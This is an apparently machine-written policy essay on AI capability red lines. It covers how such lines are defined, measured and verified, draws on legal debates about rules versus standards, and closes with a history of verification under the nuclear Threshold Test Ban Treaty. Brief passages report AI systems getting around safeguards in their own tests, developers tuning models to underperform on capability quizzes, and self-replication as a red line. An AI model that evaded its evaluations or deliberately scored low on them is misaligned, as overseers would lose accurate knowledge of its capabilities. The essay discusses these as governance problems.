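# Capability Red Lines for AI: How to Specify, Measure, Verify and Keep Them

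## What a capability red line is

A capability red line is a stated level of AI ability that developers must not let a system pass, or may let it pass only with a predetermined response, such as halting training. The idea comes from arms control and safety engineering, where people set limits in advance to avoid arguing about them during a crisis. Most proposals for AI concern a few dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control.

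OpenAI has such a line in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. If a model reaches the level of cyberattack capability that OpenAI calls critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a public appeal to governments by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, quotes this rule as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice.

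The sentence has five parts. The quantity measured is skill at attacking computer systems. The value is the level of skill at which the line is set, here "critical", however that is defined. The measuring procedure is the set of tests the company uses to find a model's level. The consequence is the halt. The last part is who sets the value and who decides whether a model has reached it, and here OpenAI does both.

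*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a line in the European Union's AI Act. The quantity is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and legislators set the value at 10<sup>25</sup>. The procedure is mostly record-keeping. A model above that value counts as one with "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. Each part is clearer than its counterpart in OpenAI's line, but the line doesn't measure what the model can do.

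### Some terms

Developers build a large AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large amount of writing, and gains most of its general knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results, such as code that runs or answers that human raters prefer. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, either during training or afterward. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to get the model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, many attempts or some extra training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Safeguards are measures that keep an ability from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts for misuse and protecting the model's files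 from theft. Most safeguards change what a user can get out of the model without changing its underlying ability.

### Neighbouring kinds of limit

People use "red line" for several other sorts of limit, and each calls for different evidence.

A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI. For example, nobody may hand the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to an AI, however good the AI might be at making it, a principle the United States and China agreed on in 2024. An inspector would check compliance by studying command procedures and would not need to test a model. A red line on behaviour concerns what a system does. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues give the example that AI systems must not autonomously copy themselves. A breach of that line is an event that an investigator could find in a log. A capability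 red line concerns what a system could do if it, or somebody using it, tried, so even an idle model can be over the line.

Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, concerns risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They insist that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who has the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. A model could therefore be below a risk threshold while its developer keeps it behind a guarded interface, and above it once anyone can download it, even though its abilities haven't changed. A compute threshold, like the European one, limits an input to training as a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for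 risk.

Early-warning levels are set below the red line itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants at a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025 proposed triggers tied to capability milestones, which would bring in stricter restrictions before a loss of control became possible. The thresholds themselves were "yet to be defined". Because developers test at intervals, the warning level has to be low enough that a model cannot advance from it to the red line between tests.

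Published red lines often blur these distinctions. The World Economic Forum's version of the self-replication red line forbids an act. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of banning the development of systems "capable of replicating" without human authorization, but lists it under behaviours, which it describes as what AI systems can do. A model that could copy itself but never has would comply with the first version and violate the second. The wording also determines how to test for compliance. The first version requires a record of what the system did, while the second requires an experiment in which testers try hard to make the system replicate.

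Persuasion is a less clear case. Among its lines on use, the Call lists a ban on deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. The ban applies only if both the capability condition and the use condition are met, so it would allow a system with superhuman persuasion to work as a language tutor. Some of the experts in London wanted to drop the use condition and bar such a system from public release because of the capability alone, which would turn the same concern into a capability red line.

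Even OpenAI's halt is a borderline case. Schuett and colleagues define a red line by capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", and a capability threshold by capabilities together with adequate mitigations. They acknowledge that neither definition is universally accepted. By their definitions, OpenAI's line is only a capability threshold, because the halt ends once the company has specified its safeguards. It is a red line under the looser definition, which requires only a fixed response. The looser definition seems more useful here, because hardly any developer has accepted a limit that no safeguard could lift.

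### From Seoul to the end of 2026

Thresholds of this kind entered international AI policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Jackson and colleagues count 16 AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and 27 countries and the European Union that signed a ministerial statement. The companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the governments agreed to help identify the levels at which risks would be severe without mitigation. The signatories therefore promised risk thresholds, which a developer could stay within by mitigating the risk, and each company was largely free to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold and how to test for it.

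The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was an attempt to get past that. Its organisers launched it in September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have since signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers endorsed no particular line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their suggested timetable was more modest than the headline demand. States would endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define a clear list through a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December they would only have opened the way to treaty negotiations, through either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by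 willing ministers.

As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with red lines among the priorities for discussion, as United Nations in Ukraine reported in *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Their reasons included recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their own tests, according to the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, technology executives signed a "morally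 binding" accord to police themselves after a White House meeting at the end of September, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went into more detail on 9 November in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories committed to early-warning systems and a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which is a start on the measuring procedure. The developers also undertook to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, which would give them a way to carry out a consequence. But the signatories did not specify a level of ability at which anyone must use those mechanisms.

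Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's target is therefore about a year later than the Call's. The next day he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He could state that limit on use in one sentence, but for frontier models he asked for "common baselines" without saying where they should lie.

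The experts in London had largely expected this. The Future Society reports that they thought governments would avoid binding constraints while competing over AI, and that they preferred to work through procurement rules, sector regulation and existing treaties. The organisers of the Call are encouraged that six workshops in five countries produced the same six areas of unacceptable risk. This is real agreement on which quantities to worry about, but nobody has shown similar agreement on the threshold values.

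### What experts want from a threshold

The best evidence on what specialists think about thresholds comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of those 379 took part in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

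Of all the statements in the survey, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that red lines should exist (1.01) and that a company which crosses one should pause development and deployment (1.27). They firmly rejected letting AI companies decide alone (−1.43), leaned against letting governments decide alone (−0.42) and favoured panels that include both, along with academics and civil society (1.08). They only weakly supported compute thresholds (0.28).

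Respondents agreed that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21), and those outside the private sector agreed much more strongly than those inside it (1.46 against 0.67). Respondents also wanted lines that outsiders can verify, but they gave only moderate support to making thresholds quantitative (0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

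In their survey, Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have given the impression that they are. The answers also date from 2024, and model capabilities have advanced rapidly in the two years since.

### Three demands

A usable red line has to be measurable, hard to game, and meaningful for governance. It is measurable if two competent teams testing the same model would reach the same verdict. It is hard to game if neither a developer nor the model itself can appear to stay under the line when the actual danger is above it. It is meaningful for governance if a crossing gives officials a good reason to impose the consequence.

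Suppose a government wants to set a red line against models that help novices make a biological weapon. It could base the line on the number of operations used in training. Participants in the consultation liked this measure, known as compute, because it is quantifiable and can be checked from outside. But 25 of the 45 called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and others pointed out that more efficient training can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The government could instead set a maximum score on a quiz about dangerous biology. A quiz costs little to run and gives a clear score, but a developer could tune the model to do badly on it, and a high score is weak evidence that a beginner using the model would succeed in a laboratory.

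The government could instead measure uplift directly, by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary sources, and comparing how far each group gets. This comes closest to measuring what officials care about, but it is slow, and somebody still has to decide how much uplift is too much. The usual phrase is "meaningful uplift". Jackson and colleagues observe that it identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The result can also still be gamed, because whoever runs the trial chooses the volunteers, the tasks and how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities.

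Some concepts are harder to measure than others. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is hard to say whether a system that gathers extra computing power for a harmless task has done anything wrong. It proposes drawing two boundaries, one for what is definitely acceptable and one for what is definitely not, and narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

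Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum list different requirements for red lines: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity, which for them includes being measurable, is equivalent to the first demand, and obvious unacceptability covers part of the third. They don't list resistance to gaming, although they do say that compliance should take more than a simple output filter. They probably leave it out because they write about behaviours, such as breaking into a computer, where the forbidden act is already the harm. A capability has to be inferred from test results, which can be misleading.

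Universality is the property with no counterpart among the three demands, and it is in tension with the survey. Russell and his colleagues want a line to apply consistently across places and times. The respondents to Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which the team took to mean frequently updated. Both wishes can hold if the forbidden outcome stays fixed while officials revise the value and tests used to represent it. But somebody must then be trusted with the revisions, and each revision could loosen the line as well as sharpen it.

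## Rules and standards: how precise a legal line should be

Lawyers have long argued about how much of a law's content to settle in advance. "Drive no faster than 90 km/h" is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit beforehand. If the law says only "Drive at a reasonable speed", it is a standard, and a court decides afterward what was reasonable in the circumstances. Red lines for AI can take either form. The European compute threshold is a rule, while a ban on models that give "meaningful uplift" would be a standard.

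Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference for law students, illustrates the choice between rules and standards with two American judges who disagreed about railway crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted a fixed duty: a driver who couldn't be sure that no train was coming had to stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Benjamin Cardozo answered that this would sometimes be foolish. For example, a driver might see an empty track, only for the train to arrive while he was walking back to his car. Cardozo preferred to ask what a prudent driver would have done. Holmes could have replied that such cases are exceptions, and that nobody can predict what a jury will call prudent.

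### What precision costs

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Colin Diver, 1983) splits precision into three properties. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words in the same way, accessible if people can apply it without much trouble, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. In Diver's example, a regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of replacing them. The regulator could bar everyone over 60. That rule is transparent but grounds many healthy pilots, and an exception for robust sixty-year-olds would require someone to define "robust". The regulator could instead bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which is close to its purpose but means different things to different people. Or it could publish tables combining factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight,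 which might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use.

Diver suggests measuring these properties by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who would apply the rule. Agreement among respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the regulator's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. The same experiment would work for a capability red line, with several testing teams judging from the same evaluation results whether the model had crossed it. The teams might all agree and still be wrong about the danger, so a line can be measurable without being congruent.

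The over-60 rule is over-inclusive, since it catches safe pilots, and under-inclusive, since it misses dangerous younger ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats such mismatches as part of what it means to have a rule. If officials may set a rule aside whenever it conflicts with its purpose, they are only applying the purpose. Gavison (1991), in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, agrees with most of Schauer's theses, including that an important function of rules is to limit powers. On this view, keeping certain decisions away from certain people means accepting some wrong answers. Standards produce errors too, because people can misread a vague command even when it seems perfectly matched to its purpose. Diver observes that greater precision therefore replaces one kind of mistake with another.

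The actual pilots' rule shows how long a crude proxy can last. The US Federal Aviation Administration adopted the age limit in 1959 while admitting that its data did not point to any specific age. Pilots challenged the limit in court and asked for exemptions, without success, and eventually persuaded Congress to order a study. The study panel reviewed a wide range of medical and simulator tests and found none accurate enough to replace age. Diver narrowly favored keeping the rule, and Congress did not raise the limit to 65 until 2007. The case for using training compute as a threshold similarly depends on the lack of a better predictor, so regulators have to reopen it whenever testing improves.

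### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to gather the information needed to set the line. With a rule, the lawmaker works out the right speed, dose or test score once, beforehand. With a standard, everyone who wants to obey has to estimate it, and a court or regulator has to determine it case by case. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to use. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be a single number or a hundred pages of tables, and a court applying a standard can weigh one fact or fifty.

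One can write the argument as an inequality. Let P be the cost of writing the command, n the number of times people apply it, c the cost of applying it once, and m the average cost of mistakes per application. The total cost is then P + n(c + m), and the rule is the cheaper choice when

n > (P<sub>rule</sub> − P<sub>standard</sub>) / [(c + m)<sub>standard</sub> − (c + m)<sub>rule</sub>]

as long as the rule costs less per application. To take purely illustrative numbers, suppose that a rule costs 50 to write and 1 each time anyone applies it, mistakes included, while a standard costs 5 to write and 4 each time. The rule costs 45 more at the start and saves 3 per application, so it is cheaper once n exceeds 15. After 10 applications the rule has cost 60 and the standard 45. After 30, the rule has cost 80 and the standard 125.

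The result changes if the rule goes out of date. If regulators must spend another 50 on each rewrite while the standard stays unchanged, each version must last for at least 17 applications for the saving of 3 per application to cover that cost. The rule may also fit its purpose worse than its drafters expected. If mistakes raise its cost per application from 1 to 4, the saving disappears and the cost of writing the rule is never recovered. Rare disasters can outweigh all the other costs. If missing a dangerous model costs 10,000 units, one extra miss in every thousand applications adds 10 to the average cost, more than three times the original saving.

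A standard can also become more like a rule with use. Once a regulator has decided a case and published its reasons, the next developer can easily follow that decision. This depends on the regulator giving reasons. Diver describes how the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks in the United States, explained decisions so little that almost no body of precedent developed.

### Trust in whoever decides

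The calculation so far assumes that whoever applies the law is trying to get the answer right. Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) gives more weight to restraining officials. Kennedy calls a command "formally realizable" if it tells an official to respond in a fixed way to facts that are easy to identify, such as a person's age. That leaves little room for favouritism, but a fixed line also lets people with bad intentions go right up to it, knowing that they are safe. Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) sets out a case for standards that also rests on accountability, because judges who apply a standard have to take responsibility for their choice and cannot claim that the text dictated it.

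Bank charters show both the appeal of discretion and the trouble with it. The Comptroller judged applicants on factors such as their earning prospects and the needs of the community, without stating how much each one counted. Diver defends this vagueness because only about 120 formal applications arrived each year during the 1970s, each depended on local conditions, and a single office tightly controlled the decisions. In a study, a Senate committee complained that the criteria exposed the office to charges of favouritism and that the office's own reviewers often disagreed. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, generally favours precision and had already asked the banking agencies for concrete standards. The approval rate rose from below 50% in 1977 to 88% in 1980, and the shift was under way well before the Comptroller announced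 a new policy.

That much leeway may be tolerable in bank licensing, where most errors lead to a failed bank or one fewer competitor. In a capability red line, it would let whoever applies the line move the threshold without changing the wording.

### Creative compliance

A weakness of precise wording is that a company can obey every rule and still escape the control that legislators intended. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call this creative compliance in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). British company law, for example, once defined a subsidiary largely by who owned most of its equity and who could appoint most of its directors. Companies that wanted to keep debts out of their group accounts set up businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition. A parent could, for instance, appoint only half of the directors and give those directors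 more votes. A legislature can tighten the definition, but advisers then look for gaps in the new one. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that simple commands invite such schemes, so some complexity in the law may be unavoidable.

John Braithwaite goes further in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and disputes the usual assumption that rules at least give certainty. He argues that rules are more certain than principles (his word for broad standards) when the conduct is simple and stable and no great economic interests are involved. He thinks principles are more certain when the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, because well-paid advisers can use a large, tangled set of rules to argue for almost anything.

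Some of his evidence comes from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors using 31 broad standards agreed with one another more closely than American inspectors using more than 500 federal requirements. No American inspector could keep 500 items in mind, so each concentrated on their own selection. This is a good reason to distrust long rulebooks, but it applies less to a single number, such as a speed limit, which any inspector can remember.

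Creative compliance also requires a quantity that people can change without changing what the rule is meant to control. A driver cannot get below 90 km/h without slowing down, but a company can reduce the number of directors it has on another company's board without losing control of that company. For a capability red line, the wording may matter less than whether a developer can easily lower the measured quantity without reducing the danger.

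### Which way frontier AI points

Capability red lines, like bank charters, involve infrequent, high-stakes decisions about complicated things, and Diver expects vague criteria to work better for such decisions. But violations of red lines are also easy to conceal, as in the transport of hazardous chemicals, where he expects clear rules to work better.

There are few frontier developers, but n can still be high because it counts every occasion on which somebody consults the line, including a developer's internal checks. If each of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments tested two models a year for three dangers, they would apply their lines 96 times a year. The testing figures are invented, like the costs above, but they show that even a small industry can use a rule often enough to justify choosing it over a standard.

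Models also differ from one another, which makes mistakes under a rule a bigger problem. A threshold written for a chatbot that answers questions about pathogens may not work for an agent that operates laboratory software. Drafters could set separate conditions for each kind of system, in a format similar to Diver's tables, but the rule would be harder to use. They could also define the line by the outcome, such as a novice completing a particular laboratory task, since outcomes vary less than the systems that help produce them.

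The most common argument for standards in this field is that rules go out of date quickly. The inequality suggests that this argument is stronger for agreements among governments than for company policies. At 96 applications a year, a rule that must last for 17 applications has to last only about nine weeks, and a company can revise its own policy that often. If agreement among governments makes each rewrite ten times as expensive, each version has to last for 167 applications, or about 21 months, which is a long time for an AI test to remain informative. Diver expects bodies with many members and divergent values to prefer open-ended wording because it requires less agreement, and the governments in Seoul did choose such wording. This avoided a dispute in the short run, but someone will have to resolve it when the first hard case arises.

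A more basic difficulty with using a standard here is that, in the cases Kaplow has in mind, a court gives the standard its content after people have acted. A red line is meant to prevent the harm from happening even once. If a system has already escaped human control, a later judgment about whether its developer behaved reasonably is of little use. An official would therefore have to apply any standard before the developer goes ahead, as with a licence. The quality of the official would then matter much more than it does for a speed limit.

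The strongest reason to prefer a rule is distrust of whoever applies it. The developer usually runs the tests and interprets the results, and under a standard it also supplies most of the information about what would be reasonable. A numerical line limits the developer's discretion, though the developer can still influence the score through its choice of tests. Alternatively, an independent body with enough staff and access could apply a standard with less risk of bias, but it would have little real independence if it relied on the developer for its facts.

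Commercial pressure is usually cited as another reason for rules. A company that has spent heavily on a model, with a rival about to release one, will be tempted to interpret "meaningful uplift" in its own favour, and a number would be harder to reinterpret. But Braithwaite counts large economic interests as a reason to prefer principles, because companies with a lot at stake will pay to find ways of meeting a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Both arguments seem right, but for different quantities. Commercial pressure favours a rule when a developer can lower the number only by making the model less dangerous, and a standard when there are easier ways to lower it.

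Rivals also need to see that others are complying. A company that would accept a pause if its competitors did the same gets little reassurance from hearing that they are all being reasonable. But a precise rule helps only if outsiders can observe the quantity it limits. An exact score on a secret test, run on the developer's own premises, gives a rival no more evidence of compliance than a vague promise.

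### Mixed forms

Legislators can combine rules and standards within one regime. *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* (Cunningham, 2007) argues that the labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" are useful for individual provisions but misleading for complex regulatory systems. The parts of a single red line can also differ in precision. OpenAI's halt, for example, is a fairly definite consequence attached to a much less definite value, and even an exact consequence has little effect if nobody can say when it applies.

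Under a rebuttable presumption, a model that crosses a numerical threshold is presumed dangerous unless its developer shows that it is an exception. The European compute threshold works roughly this way. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is valuable when the developer holds most of the evidence. The weakness is that regulators can grant so many exceptions that the rule has little effect. Diver warns that handling waiver requests may also take up many of the resources that a rule was supposed to save. The aviation authority avoided this by promptly refusing every pilot who asked for a waiver, but refusing every request turns a presumption into a fixed rule.

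Tax authorities often back detailed rules with a general anti-avoidance standard, which lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to get around the rules. An AI law could similarly count the operations used in each training run and forbid developers to divide up a run in order to stay under the limit. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes such clauses as notoriously difficult to apply in countries with a long history of detailed tax rules, but arguably essential to public trust in the system. Officials have to infer purpose, and companies nearly always have some respectable reason for what they did. The clause probably works best as a deterrent to the crudest schemes.

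Under a safe harbour, by contrast, the main requirement is a standard, such as a duty to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, and anyone who stays within a stated number automatically counts as complying. Small developers benefit most, since they get certainty without paying for a long assessment. But a safe harbour that is too generous protects dangerous models, and officials cannot act against them until someone changes the number. A presumption set too low does less harm, because it makes developers of harmless models argue their case. This is a good reason to prefer presumptions where a missed crossing could be catastrophic, or at least to make safe harbours expire unless a regulator renews them.

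### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply this literature to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles of safe development and deployment, that regulators closely supervise how developers do this, and that governments urgently build the capacity to supervise. They expect that the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. They base this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. A UK government report on goals-based and rules-based regulation similarly lists the amount of innovation in a sector and the information a regulator has at different times among the factors that affect the choice.

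The last of those assumptions doesn't justify letting developers decide whether their own model has passed a test for dangerous biology, even though they may well be the best people to invent the test. The recommendation avoids that outcome only if close supervision arrives at the same time as the principles, because a government that adopts the principles but puts off building a capable regulator has in effect chosen self-regulation.

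Black (2008) observed that in financial regulation, principles can help build trust between regulators and firms, but they work only if there is already a good deal of trust. Britain's Financial Services Authority had relied heavily on principles before the banking crisis. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach does not work with people who have no principles. The crisis also hit countries with detailed rulebooks, so it is weak evidence against principles themselves and better evidence against relying on them without strong supervision.

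Even with good supervision, the move from principles to rules needs a trigger. A company that benefits from flexible wording can always argue that the science is too immature for a number, and in a field that changes this quickly, the argument will usually be plausible. A law could set a date on which a provisional numerical line takes effect unless the regulator publishes a better one. The provisional line would be crude, like the age limit for pilots, but it would give developers a reason to help improve it.

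## How arms control thresholds were measured and kept

Governments have set numerical limits on weapons for about a century, and their disputes over measurement are well documented. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons had no special physical meaning. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the US and Soviet delegations were told to agree on a text and leave the figure blank for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to settle at their summit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry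 Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 at the defense secretary's insistence. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, and van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

The limit did not take effect until 1976, and both countries used the delay to test large weapons. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that the last big tests had provided enough data to certify the warheads for the next generation of missiles.

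The negotiators also had to decide what counted as a weapons test. Soviet engineers used nuclear explosives to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, and such blasts could also teach weapons designers something. Each country therefore declared its test sites. Any nuclear explosion inside them counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere came under a companion treaty with the same limit for single blasts. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, points out in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that this removed the need to judge the purpose of each explosion, which would have been impossible. Because designers could not predict yields exactly, the two sides also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations and not count as violations.

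### Reading a yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, much as an earthquake does. Seismologists average the strength of the first waves to arrive at many stations into a magnitude, m, and convert it into a yield, Y, using a curve fitted to explosions of known size:

m = A + B log<sub>10</sub> Y

The constants A and B depend on the test site. The United States knew the true yields of its own tests and some French ones, so its curve described Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

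The American constants were secret at the time, but the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a later pair of curves, with Y in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log<sub>10</sub> Y

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log<sub>10</sub> Y

Suppose a Soviet test yields exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176, or 6.126. An analyst who applies the Nevada curve to that magnitude gets a logarithm of 2.623, or about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. On the same curve, even a Soviet test of 48 kilotons would appear to reach 150.

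The figure of 420 kilotons comes from extending the Nevada curve beyond the tests it describes, which were below 150 kilotons. But *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) has a second pair of curves that gives a larger error, with a 150-kiloton test estimated at about 470. The Americans had also seen the effect in 1965, when they exploded 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island and the Nevada curve gave a yield of 300.

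The remedy was to subtract a correction from the magnitude, nearly 0.4 in the worked example. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This reduced the chance of missing a violation but raised the risk of a false accusation, because the 150-kiloton test in the example would still be measured at about 250 kilotons.

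The inadequate correction probably did lead to false accusations. Throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the correction. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blamed a failure to allow for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Any country testing right up to the limit could be expected to have some estimates above it.

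### When an error helps a cheater

Defense officials told Congress that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. If the errors are random, a 300-kiloton test has about 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. The chance that two such tests would both measure 150 or less is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

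Those odds can be multiplied only if the errors in each test are independent. The Office says that most of the uncertainty about the Soviet site was systematic, meaning that the same mistake affected every test. A country that knew its rival was consistently underestimating its tests could have exploited the error every time. The low odds were therefore a good answer to the claim that a cheater could safely test at up to 300 kilotons, but the instruments still needed to be calibrated at the Soviet site.

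Combining yield estimates from different kinds of seismic wave reduces only random error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K<sup>1/√Z</sup>, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Averaging does not remove an error that all the methods share. To correct that, someone has to explode a device of known yield at the test site and compare that yield with the seismic estimate.

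Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange such data only after both had ratified it. The US Senate held off on ratification partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. This delayed the data exchange, which could have reduced those doubts.

### The cable in the ground

President Reagan wanted to measure on site instead, with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, but near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

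In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the method measure an American bomb, and the Americans went to Kazakhstan a month later. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, the cables in Nevada gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which made the American test look like a violation. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, and both results were within the expected error.

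The joint experiments confirmed the geological bias, and a new protocol combined the two approaches. The other side could use its own cable to measure tests above 50 kilotons. It could also inspect tests above 35 kilotons and use three seismic stations in the testing country. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. Soviet teams then monitored two American tests, but American teams had none to monitor because the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

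The protocol settled how to measure future tests, and the dispute over past tests faded. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the Soviet record consistent with observing the limit. Ifft, writing two decades later, says it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose.

Van der Vink and Paine see the dispute as largely a pretext, because the agencies that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed any stricter limit on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped put seismometers around the Soviet test site, so this view comes from one side. But a former Pentagon official said much the same in 1988, writing that opponents of a test ban saw the cable's limitations as virtues, since it was useless for finding secret tests and time spent on it delayed a full ban.

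### How much verification is enough

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two. They reasoned that seismometers would reveal a sustained programme of tests above the limit, and that a single undetected test above it would gain the Soviet Union too little to matter. This is the idea behind "adequate" verification. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave a well-known version in 1988, saying that monitoring must detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

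By that test, the required accuracy depends on what a violator could gain and how quickly. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the problem to a treaty that confines two countries to opposite banks of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to deter a crossing depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the other side. People who disagree about what a violator could gain will therefore disagree about how much accuracy is required, even if they accept the same measurements.

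The required accuracy can also shift to match what the instrument can achieve. In the 1980s the administration began to treat a factor of 1.3 as the acceptable uncertainty, and many people suspected that it chose the figure because CORRTEX could meet it. Nobody had shown that a Soviet test slightly over the limit had become dangerous enough to justify the stricter standard.

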